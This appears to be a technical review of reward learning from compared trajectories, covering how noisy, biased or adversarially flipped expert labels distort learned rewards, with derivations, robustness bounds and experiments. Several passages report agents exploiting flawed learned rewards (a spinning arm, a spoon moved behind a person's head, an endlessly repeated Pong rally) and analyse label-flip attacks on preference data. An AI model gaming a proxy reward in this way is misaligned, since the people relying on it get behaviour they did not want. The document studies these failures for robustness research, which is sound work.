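# How the Quality and Consistency of Expert Preferences Affect Reward Learning from Compared Trajectories

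## How a reward is learned from compared trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine using comparisons of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of behaviour, and the machine learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. In the preference-based version, an expert instead watches two recordings of the machine at work and says which is better. A program fits a reward function to many such answers, and the machine trains on the fitted function. The machine learns its goal from those answers, so mistakes and inconsistencies in them can affect its behaviour.

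The method suits tasks in which good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, such as walking. The walker, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator, is a standard test task with a hand-written reward. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a walker on that reward, and it reached the maximum score while using only one leg. They then compared 200 pairs of clips of its behaviour themselves, and the walker learned to use both legs.

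### Two clips and a formula

At every time step the walker is in some state (the angles and speeds of its joints, say) and takes an action (the force it applies at each joint). Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of one. Experts usually see segments because these are quick to judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to deep neural networks, used clips of one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair.

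Say that segment A shows the walker striding upright and segment B shows it hopping on one leg. A reward model, usually a neural network, takes in a state and an action and puts out a number. The sum of those numbers along a segment is the segment's return, R(A) or R(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two returns into a probability that the expert prefers A:

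P(A ≻ B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(A) − R(B)]))

The returns affect the expert's choice only through the gap between them. If A, the stride, has a return of 5 and B, the hop, has a return of 3, the gap is 2. With β = 1, the expert then picks the stride with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

The parameter β is the expert's rationality, meaning how strongly the choices depend on the difference in return. With the same gap of 2, the expert picks the clip with the higher return with probability 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 3. At β = 0, the expert picks either clip with equal probability. In the limit of infinite β, the expert always picks the clip with the higher return, and researchers call such an expert an oracle. In practice, an oracle is a program that looks up a known reward. Many experiments use such programs in place of people, sometimes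 with deliberate errors.

Comparisons can't determine the reward's scale, or its offset when the clips are equally long. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step of equally long clips doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves them unchanged. So researchers commonly leave β out of the fitting, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the fitted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

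Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it predicts the expert's answers as well as possible. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the pairs:

loss = −Σ [y·log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y)·log P(B ≻ A)]

Here y is 1 if the expert chose A, 0 if the expert chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. With the walker's two clips and a predicted probability of 0.88, an answer of A adds 0.13 to the loss and an answer of B adds 2.13. The slope that lowers the predicted gap after an answer of B is also about seven times as steep as the slope that raises it after an answer of A. The model therefore learns more from answers it predicted to be unlikely, so an expert's mistake changes the fit more when the model confidently predicts the correct answer than when the pair is close.

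### The loop

Training usually alternates between the policy and the reward model:

1. The walker acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts them into segments and chooses pairs. It can do so at random, or it can look for pairs that promise more information. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than random choice.
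3. The expert picks a segment, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the return that the reward model predicts, and the cycle starts again.

Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1 percent of their agents' interactions with the environment, and 700 comparisons were enough for simulated robots to perform nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The reward model has to estimate the reward for all the other behavior. This makes the method practical, because experts have to judge so little, but it also means that a wrong answer affects the estimates for behavior well beyond the two clips compared.

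PEBBLE, the algorithm on which many later experiments build, reduces the number of answers this loop needs. The agent first practises with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips to be compared show varied movement rather than random twitching. It then enters the loop, using a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. Each time the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all of that experience. With 1,400 error-free answers from a program, Lee and colleagues matched the performance of training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks.

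### Early mistakes in the loop and in a fixed set

The alternative is to collect all the comparisons first, then fit the reward model once and train the policy on it. A wrong answer in this fixed set distorts the reward and therefore the policy, but it cannot change which pairs the expert judges, because the expert has already finished.

When reward learning alternates with training, an expert's early mistake can affect which trajectories are compared later. Suppose that early in training, when the walker mostly falls over, the expert carelessly marks a crawl as better than a shaky attempt to stand. The refitted reward model scores crawling higher, so the next round of training produces more crawling, and the next batch of pairs consists largely of crawls. Even if the expert answers every later question correctly, they may only be choosing the better of two crawls.

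Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) showed in *PB²* how much learning can depend on the first answers. In a simple navigation task, they gave two algorithms the same four initial answers, after which both reward models favoured the wrong region of the map. After 20 answers, the algorithm with a single agent was still stuck there, while the other, which trained several deliberately different agents, had escaped. This example was chosen to illustrate failure. In their averages over five runs of a navigation task, the single agent had caught up by the tenth answer, so a bad start can delay learning without preventing it.

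Wrong labels can also undo some of what the agent has already learned. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) flipped 30 percent of the preference labels for a walker and a four-legged robot. Performance dropped sharply when PEBBLE switched from unsupervised pre-training to training on the learned reward. The researchers attribute the drop to noisy labels biasing the reward model, which distorts the agent's estimates of future reward and so pushes the policy away from what it had learned in pre-training.

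Even so, a fixed set of comparisons is not safer overall. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, results were poor even though a program answered them without error. In the video game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had not been trained on comparisons of such behaviour. If comparisons had been collected throughout training, an expert would have seen those rallies in a later pair and could have marked them down, if the reward model was still being updated. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) reports that its main failures when collecting comparisons during training came from fixing the reward too early. In one run, with a single person answering, the learned reward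 for landing a simulated spacecraft was high near the ground at any speed of descent.

### How an expert can fall short

"Noisy" answers can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Random error is the simplest. For example, the expert means to choose the stride but presses the wrong key. Studies often simulate this with uniform errors, which flip every label with the same probability, the error rate ε. But people are more likely to slip when two clips look alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises errors of this kind, whose likelihood depends on what the trajectories show. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for mistakes on close calls. At β = 1 it predicts 45 percent wrong answers for a gap of 0.2, but only 0.25 percent for a gap of 6. Because the model predicts almost no slips on obvious pairs,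 Christiano and colleagues assumed, when fitting, that 10 percent of answers were random whatever the gap.

Systematic bias pushes answers in a constant direction. For example, an expert might remember the end of a clip best. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks with simulated experts, models this short-sightedness by giving each time step 10 percent less weight than the one after it, so a step 20 places before the end counts for 12 percent of its value. Such an expert could prefer a walker that stumbles and recovers to one that strides well and trips at the end. The answers are perfectly repeatable, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias.

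A researcher can detect an expert's contradictions without knowing the true reward. The expert may judge the same pair differently on two days, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of returns agrees with all three of those preferences. The loss on them is lowest when the three returns are equal, so the model learns nothing from them about which clip is best.

A careful, consistent expert can also give answers that don't fit the formula, because it assumes that people add up reward along the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes instead that people judge by regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When there are several experts, each may be consistent by a different standard. If one prefers a fast walker and another a smooth one, their pooled answers can look like those of a single inconsistent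 expert. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels gave somewhat worse results than a program's labels on most of the Atari games they tried, and they named inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason.

The error rate combines all of this, since it counts every label that contradicts the reward taken as true. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports two datasets of human comparisons, for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, in which 60 and 55 percent of the labels contradict that reward. The paper treats this as noise, but random labelling would contradict the reward only about half the time, and carelessness alone does not raise the rate above that. Unless the excess is due to chance, it suggests a bias or a standard of judgement that the reward does not capture.

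### What studies measure

Three outcomes recur in the experiments. The first is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are pairs not used to fit the reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls a pair concordant if the human preferred the segment with the higher learned return, and accuracy is the share of concordant pairs. The second is the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, either step by step or between the rankings of whole trajectories. The third is the true return of the trained policy. Researchers run the policy and score it with the true reward, which was withheld from the learning algorithm. *B-Pref* divides this score by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward to get the normalized return. A value of 1 means that the two policies have the same true return.

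These measures can disagree, and accuracy is the easiest to misread. It depends on who labelled the held-out set. If 20 percent of the labels are randomly flipped, a perfect reward model scores 80 percent, while a model that has learned an expert's bias can score close to 100 percent on labels with the same bias. Accuracy also covers only the kinds of behaviour in the set. If the better walkers in every clip happen to lean forward, a model that rewards leaning predicts the labels very well, but a policy trained on it may lean until it falls over. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2022) found failures of this type even when they added comparisons of fresh trajectories over 50 rounds. The reward model ended with very low test error, but the policy still did poorly on the true reward.

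Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found a milder mismatch between predicting preferences and training good policies, using simulated aircraft tasks with an oracle as the expert. In two of three tasks, their decision trees were better than neural networks at predicting which trajectory the oracle preferred, yet the networks trained better policies. In the formation-flying task, the median tree's policy lost 12 percent of the performance gap between a policy trained on the true reward and a random one, while the median network's policy lost none. They measured accuracy on the same comparisons used for fitting, which inflates the trees' accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than that of Tien and colleagues.

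An inexact learned reward can also train a better policy than the true reward. With 1,400 answers from an oracle, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots that performed slightly better than those trained on the true reward. They attribute this to the learned reward also crediting the movements that usually lead up to success, which makes it easier to learn from. True return is therefore the measure closest to what a user cares about. Measuring it, however, requires a known true reward, which does not exist for the behaviours that people most want to teach by comparison. When Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, they could only show videos of the result.

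## What the mathematics predicts when an expert errs

Uniform errors are the easiest kind to analyse, because every answer has the same chance ε of coming out reversed. Suppose an expert judges two clips as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with β = 1, but sometimes presses the wrong key. Let Δ be the true return of clip A minus that of clip B, and let σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) be the probability that the expert prefers A. The recorded answer is A if the expert prefers A and presses the right key, which has probability (1 − ε)·σ(Δ), or if the expert prefers B and presses the wrong key, which has probability ε·[1 − σ(Δ)]. Adding the two gives the observed probability of an answer of A:

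q = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula for language models that learn from compared answers. Here ε is the rate of wrong key presses and does not include the expert's misjudgements of close pairs. When the true rewards of two answers differ by 1, about 27 percent of the expert's choices contradict the true reward if there are no wrong key presses, and about 32 percent do if ε = 0.1.

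### The order survives but the gaps shrink

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows what happens to the order of the two clips:

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)·[σ(Δ) − 1/2]

When ε is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the expert still chooses the better clip in more than half of the comparisons. At 0.5 the factor is zero and the answers carry no information. Above 0.5 it is negative and the expert chooses the worse clip more often. An expert with an error rate of 0.7 is therefore as informative as one with an error rate of 0.3, if the learner reverses the answers.

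Estimates of the sizes of the gaps are less accurate. A learner that ignores the errors assumes that q equals σ of the gap, so with plenty of data on a pair it estimates the gap as ln[q / (1 − q)]. The table gives these estimates.

| True gap | Gap read at ε = 0.1 | Gap read at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 0.85 |

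Errors shrink large gaps more than small ones, which can change the policy. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would not, because comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward. Near a tie, the inferred gap is about (1 − 2ε) times the true gap, so at ε = 0.1 a gap of 0.2 keeps about four fifths of its size, while a gap of 4 keeps about half. The last row gives the upper limit on the inferred gap. There is a limit because the worse clip still wins at least a share ε of the comparisons, however much better the other clip is.

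The inferred gaps may not match any sum of per-step rewards. Suppose every good step of the walker is worth 1 and every other step 0. One pair of clips differs by a single good step, and another by four. At ε = 0.1 the learner infers a gap of 0.78 for the first pair, which makes a good step worth 0.78, and a gap of 2.05 for the second, which makes it worth 0.51. A reward model that sums rewards over each clip can't reproduce both gaps, so training produces a compromise that depends on how often each kind of pair occurs in the data.

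Even a reward model that ranks every trajectory correctly can rank policies wrongly. In one hypothetical case, a reward model learns only from comparisons with one failed trajectory, so it can reproduce the recorded preferences exactly. A cautious policy always earns 1.5 more than the failed trajectory. A risky policy earns 4 more half of the time and otherwise fails too, so it is better on average, earning 2 more. At ε = 0.1, the learned averages are 1.12 for the cautious policy and 1.02 for the risky one. Training on the learned reward would therefore favour the cautious policy, even though the expert's errors had no particular direction.

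The inferred gaps change again when the expert is an oracle with uniform errors added, a common set-up in simulations. The better clip then wins with probability 1 − ε whatever the gap, so at ε = 0.1 the learner infers a gap of 2.20 for every pair, including near-ties. Individual answers show which clip is better but not by how much. Any proportionality in the learned reward has to come from fitting many overlapping pairs at once.

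A learner that knows ε can avoid the shrinkage by fitting q instead of σ(Δ). Christiano and colleagues did this in effect by assuming that 10 percent of answers were random. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this is the formula above with ε = 0.05.

### The cost in comparisons

Knowing ε removes the distortion, but the learner still needs more data. Take a nearly tied pair and ask the expert about it n times. Close to a tie, σ(Δ) is about 1/2 + Δ/4, so the expected share of answers for the better clip exceeds one half by (1 − 2ε)·Δ/4. Chance makes the observed share vary around its expected value with a standard error of about 1 / (2√n). To tell the clips apart, the excess has to stand out from this variation, and the ratio of the two is

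(1 − 2ε)·Δ·√n / 2

To keep the ratio constant while ε grows, n has to grow as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which is a factor of 1.6 at an error rate of 10 percent, 6.3 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent. For a gap of 0.2 and an excess of two standard errors, the expert has to answer the same question 400 times at an error rate of zero, 625 times at 10 percent, 2,500 times at 30 percent and 10,000 times at 40 percent. In practice, a reward model pools many pairs that differ in similar ways rather than relying on repeated answers to one question, and the same factor applies to the pool if its pairs are close.

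On obvious pairs, a learner needs far more comparisons to measure how much better one clip is than to find out which is better. At an error rate of ε = 0.3, a single answer is right 69 percent of the time for a gap of 4, against 52 percent for a gap of 0.2, so the learner soon identifies the better clip in an obvious pair. It infers the size of the gap from how rarely the worse clip wins, which at a gap of 4 is only 1.8 percent of the time without wrong key presses. Uniform errors add many more of these wins. By the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer, a learner that knows ε needs about nine times as many comparisons at 10 percent errors, and about 75 times as many at 30 percent, to measure a gap of 4 as precisely as it could without errors.

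Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same factor for a whole model rather than a single pair. Their bound on the error in the learned parameters grows as

[1 / (1 − 2ε)]·√(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons, so the number of comparisons for a given accuracy again grows as 1 / (1 − 2ε)². They prove it for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on compared answers without a separate reward model, and explain that their corrected loss works for reward models too. The proof assumes that flips are random and equally likely everywhere, that the learner knows their rate, and that the parameters are bounded. The bound shrinks towards zero only for models that are linear in fixed features, and turning it into a guarantee about the policy also requires data that vary in every feature. For neural networks it contains a remainder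 that more data does not remove. Since the reward models in most experiments are neural networks, the factors of 1.6, 6.3 and 25 are a guide rather than a guarantee.

There is some evidence that random label noise averages out in large models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6 percent of which differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, although the paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons. This noise falls mostly on close pairs, however, so the result does not show that a third of the labels on obvious pairs could be wrong without harm.

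### Errors on close and obvious pairs

Misranking two nearly equal trajectories usually does less harm than misranking two very unequal ones, partly because the learner has less return to lose. If the learner comes to prefer a walk with a return of 4.9 to one with a return of 5, it loses 0.1, whereas if it comes to prefer a fall to a walk, it can lose nearly all of the return.

Errors also distort the fit less when the gap Δ is small. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that uniform errors shift the preference probability that a DPO model learns by 2ε·|σ(Δ) − 1/2|, which also follows from the formula for q. The shift is zero at a tie, and at ε = 0.1 it is 0.01 for a gap of 0.2 and nearly 0.10 for a gap of 4.

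A single wrong answer has a similar pattern. Reversing an answer changes the slope of the loss, with respect to the predicted gap Δ, by exactly 1, whatever the gap. But the number of correct answers needed to balance one error is e^Δ, so it grows with the gap. When the model correctly predicts a gap of 4, the slope has a magnitude of 0.018 for each correct answer and 0.982 for a wrong one, so it takes about 55 correct answers to balance one error. At a gap of 0.2, the magnitudes are 0.45 and 0.55, and 1.2 correct answers are enough. The stride and the hop had a gap of 2, which gives the factor of about seven.

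Errors on obvious pairs, however, are easier to find. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the lowest possible error rate for deciding, from one answer, whether an expert answered normally or in reverse. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, even a detector that knows the true reward errs at a rate of 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the reward gap between the two options. That is 45 percent for a gap of 0.2, barely better than a coin toss, and 1.8 percent for a gap of 4. To identify every reversed label among n comparisons, the detector needs gaps of about ln n or more, or 6.9 for a thousand comparisons. In practice the learner doesn't know the true reward and must judge labels with a partly trained model. Liang and colleagues consider a case in which 30 percent of labels are flipped and the better answer in each pair wins 60 percent of the time. They calculate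 that the ordinary loss reliably separates wrong labels from right ones only once the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values.

These predictions apply to errors without a common direction. If an expert slightly favours the walker that leans forward in every close pair, each misjudgement has little effect, but they all shift the learned reward in the same direction.

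### How much damage a small bias can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far the inferred reward parameters end up from the true ones when the learner's model of a person is slightly wrong. All of their results concern demonstrations, in which a person performs the task instead of comparing recordings of it. The learner assumes a formula for how people choose actions given a reward, usually that better actions are exponentially more likely, and picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable.

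Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed formula. In every such case, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the formula in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest that the parameter space allows. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large if that space is large enough. The result holds even when each observed action is the demonstrator's single most likely one, so it doesn't depend on an unlucky draw of actions that the demonstrator rarely takes.

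A small example shows how a learner's formula for a person's choices can be accurate on average and still lead to a badly wrong inference. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. If the reward parameter θ is close to 0, low numbers earn more, and if it is close to 1, high numbers do. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is almost 0, this person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The true θ is almost 0, so the inference is almost as wrong as possible. Hong and colleagues measure the difference between the person and the formula with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over all the person's possible actions. The interval can be so narrow that the person hardly ever picks a number from it, so overvaluing it barely affects this average, even though the one observed choice lies inside it.

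Hong and colleagues point out that the construction needs an adversary who places the quirk exactly on the observed actions. A person with such a quirk would almost never produce those data.

Their second theorem rules such cases out and gives a linear bound:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c)·(average divergence between person and formula)

The average runs over the states that the person visits, and c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action peaks as the reward parameters vary. The bound requires the data to single out one best set of parameters. It also requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. An action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises then can't become more likely again as the parameter rises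 further. Hong and colleagues give an example that violates this condition on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

The left side is the squared distance, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the distance. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence in terms of the bias's size for two kinds of bias, false beliefs about the consequences of actions and too little weight on the future. These bounds grow linearly with the bias, but they are loose. The bound for false beliefs contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step relative to the one before. Their grid tasks use γ = 0.98, so this factor alone is 2,500.

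The tests are more encouraging than the bounds. In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were short-sighted. In a simulated lunar lander, they either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the task. In both settings, reward error stayed small when the divergence was small. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the lander game, trained a policy to imitate them, and treated that policy as the true human demonstrator. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred landing site fell as the learner's assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy. But each test had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the tests are weak evidence about reward models with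 thousands of parameters, which can go wrong in many more ways.

Other work on demonstrations shows how much a bias can matter when the learner ignores it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that assumed noisy rationality, on random tasks and a driving task. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see the distant one. The learner assumes that they saw both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

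AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate's summary of their own paper, reports that a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the environment's dynamics can lead to an incorrect inferred reward under all three standard models of behaviour, even with unlimited data. This is compatible with the linear bounds of Hong and colleagues for the same two biases because the criteria differ. Skalse and Abate count an inferred reward as correct only if it leads to the same best policies as the true one, or to the same ranking of all policies, and a reward close to the true one can fail that test.

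### What carries over to comparisons

The first theorem doesn't apply directly to comparisons, because its proof needs continuous actions and an expert comparing two clips has only two possible answers. A large distortion therefore can't be confined to a narrow interval of actions. Close pairs are still vulnerable in a related way, since a bias that moves the probability of an answer from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses which answer is more likely. If a dataset held only near-ties, and only the more likely answer to each, the learner could infer the opposite of the true reward. This case is as contrived as the one in the theorem's proof, because real answers to such questions would be split almost evenly.

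The second theorem doesn't carry over as it stands either. Uniform errors violate its assumption, because on an obvious pair the probability of a wrong answer levels off at ε instead of continuing to fall. But a similar bound is easy to derive if the return is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and smoothness. The cross-entropy loss is then convex in the weights. With unlimited data, the learner's fitted weights satisfy

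distance from the true weights ≤ (B / c)·(average of |q − σ(Δ)|)

where q is the expert's actual probability of preferring A in each pair, B is the largest difference in features between two clips, and c is the smallest curvature of the loss. Here the distance itself is linear in the deviation. The bound covers systematic bias as well as random error, and for uniform errors the average deviation is always below ε. A slightly wrong expert therefore yields a slightly wrong reward, as long as c is not close to zero.

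The curvature is low when most pairs are obvious, which weakens the bound. It is zero when two features always vary together, as leaning forward and walking well did in the earlier example, and the bound is then useless. For neural networks, the loss isn't convex in the weights, so the derivation fails.

Some biases carry over from demonstrations to comparisons more than others. A demonstrator who misjudges a lander's engines flies badly, but an expert comparing two recorded landings can see how they ended and need not predict anything. False beliefs about consequences therefore matter less in comparisons, unless the expert judges a clip by what might have happened instead. Short-sightedness can affect both, since an expert comparing clips can give too much weight to one part of a clip.

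### Bounds for corrupted comparisons

Several recent papers prove guarantees for comparisons without assuming that errors are random. The guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses which answers to corrupt. Few experts are malicious, but the guarantees cover every pattern of mistakes up to a given amount, including unforeseen biases.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies a fixed set of compared trajectories. An adversary inspects the data and may change the answer, the recorded trajectories or both in up to a share ε of the pairs. The learner repeatedly fits the reward to the share 1 − ε of pairs whose answers are most likely under the current model, and leaves out the rest. In most versions of the method, it then plans cautiously, using a set of rewards that remain compatible with the data. The proofs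 assume that rewards are bounded, that the original answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that both the reward and the dynamics are linear in known features.

The guarantee depends on coverage, or how fully the compared trajectories vary. If they vary in every feature, the bound on lost return grows roughly in proportion to ε. If they vary only in the ways that matter for the policy the learner is compared with, the bound grows as ε^(1/4), or as √ε with a different algorithm and a further coverage condition. At ε = 0.01, these terms are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, before they are multiplied by other factors.

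Coverage matters because an adversary can concentrate its changes. Suppose that only 5 percent of the pairs differ in how smoothly the walker moves. An adversary who may alter 5 percent of the answers can reverse every answer about those pairs, and the learner will learn that jerky movement is better. Ten times as much data of the same kind doesn't help, because the adversary may then alter ten times as many answers. Uniform errors at the same rate would leave most of the answers about smoothness intact, and more data would average out the errors.

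The other factors make the bounds weak in practice. With full coverage, the bound contains the cube of the trajectory's length. If each step earns at most 1, a trajectory of 50 steps can return at most 50, while 50³ is 125,000. So, ignoring the remaining constants, the bound is informative only if the adversary alters less than about 0.04 percent of the data. The bound is useful for seeing how the damage grows with ε, but not for estimating its size realistically.

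*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result under a stronger assumption, that wrong labels are rare outliers. Under regularity conditions, its method recovers the true reward and identifies the outliers as the data grow, provided the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. For example, wrong labels might rise from 100 in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million. The proof does not cover an expert who is wrong 10 percent of the time, however many questions they answer.

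Similar work exists for language models. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies labels that are both randomly scrambled to protect the labellers' privacy and altered by an adversary who inspects them first. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes that an adversary can flip a fixed number of labels, and gives worst-case bounds for methods that discard suspicious comparisons. The bounds have one term for the flipped labels that remain and another for the bias that the defence introduces even when nobody has tampered with the data. They hold only for models that are linear in fixed features.

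The bounds above are for data collected in advance. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse a learner that gathers comparisons as it trains. In each of K rounds, one or more experts compare its latest trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each expert's answers may deviate from the ideal probabilities in any way, as long as the deviations total no more than ω. The learner's shortfall is the difference between the best achievable probability of beating the reference and its own, summed over the rounds. With one expert and known dynamics, their algorithm keeps this shortfall to about √K + ω, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Adding experts reduces only the √K term.

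Ignoring the deviations can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that treats every answer as reliable has a shortfall of about ω·√K. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 10, that is 1,000 instead of 110. The deviations multiply the shortfall because the learner is overconfident about a biased estimate and keeps choosing trajectories based on it. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about.

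An expert with a constant error rate eventually exceeds any fixed budget, because the deviations keep adding up. At ε = 0.1 and a typical gap of 4, they come to nearly 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, which weakens the guarantee. Yet if the errors are uniform, they don't change which policy is most likely to beat the reference, because the observed probability of beating it is ε plus (1 − 2ε) times the true probability. The worst-case bound has to allow for an expert whose errors all favour the same bad policy, who can have the same error rate as one who presses the wrong key at random.

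## Experiments with simulated experts who make mistakes

Researchers can give a simulated expert exactly the faults they want to study and compare it with an oracle, which has none. The comparison is necessary because reward learning often falls well short of the true reward even when every answer is correct.

A policy can score low even when the expert makes no mistakes, partly because the expert has compared too few trajectories. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) reports results for PEBBLE, run with *B-Pref*'s code and an oracle as the expert. The walker's normalized return was 0.21 with 50 comparisons, 0.34 with 100 and 0.74 with 500. A four-legged robot reached 0.56 with 500 comparisons, and a robot arm with a sweeping task reached only 0.28 with 10,000. These figures are averages over the whole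 of training, so a policy that learns slowly scores low even if it ends up good. The harm from an expert's mistakes is therefore the drop from the oracle's result on the same task, not the drop from 1.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

A large supply of error-free answers doesn't always help either. Tien and colleagues tested this in three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by running a policy trained on the true reward and replacing some of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. An oracle compared every pair in sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, which makes 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They fitted the reward model once to each set, then used it to train a new policy for a million steps. The table gives averages over three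 runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | 83% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
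| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

With more comparisons, accuracy rose in every task, but success rose much only in feeding. In the reaching task, the largest dataset led to the worst true return, −43, compared with −13 for the smallest dataset and −6 for a policy trained on the true reward. This happened because the learned reward was wrong, not because policy training was weak. When both policies were scored by the learned reward, the one trained on it earned 45 and the one trained on the true reward earned 3.

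In the recordings of the arm, fast joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher reward. The reward model therefore slightly rewarded speed, and the new policy folded the arm and spun it faster than in any recording. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly every recording. The model rewarded a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing behaviour that differed from the recordings, but this made the policies worse.

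The reward model's inputs also matter. In the reaching task, joint angles and joint speeds have no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractor features greatly improved the policy, and the more of them remained, the worse it did. Removing distractors didn't help in feeding, because the misleading feature there, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, is also part of the true reward. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, which is relevant to the task, success in feeding fell from 97 percent in that set of runs to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99 percent of the time, so it was the reward model, rather than the policy, that needed information about the food.

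### The effect of a few wrong answers

Tien and colleagues then tested four experts, each with one fault. One answered according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and another reversed 10 percent of its answers at random. A third gave each time step 1 percent less weight than the next, and a fourth skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. The policies became much worse, but accuracy stayed high. With the Bradley–Terry expert and the expert that skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with the oracle.

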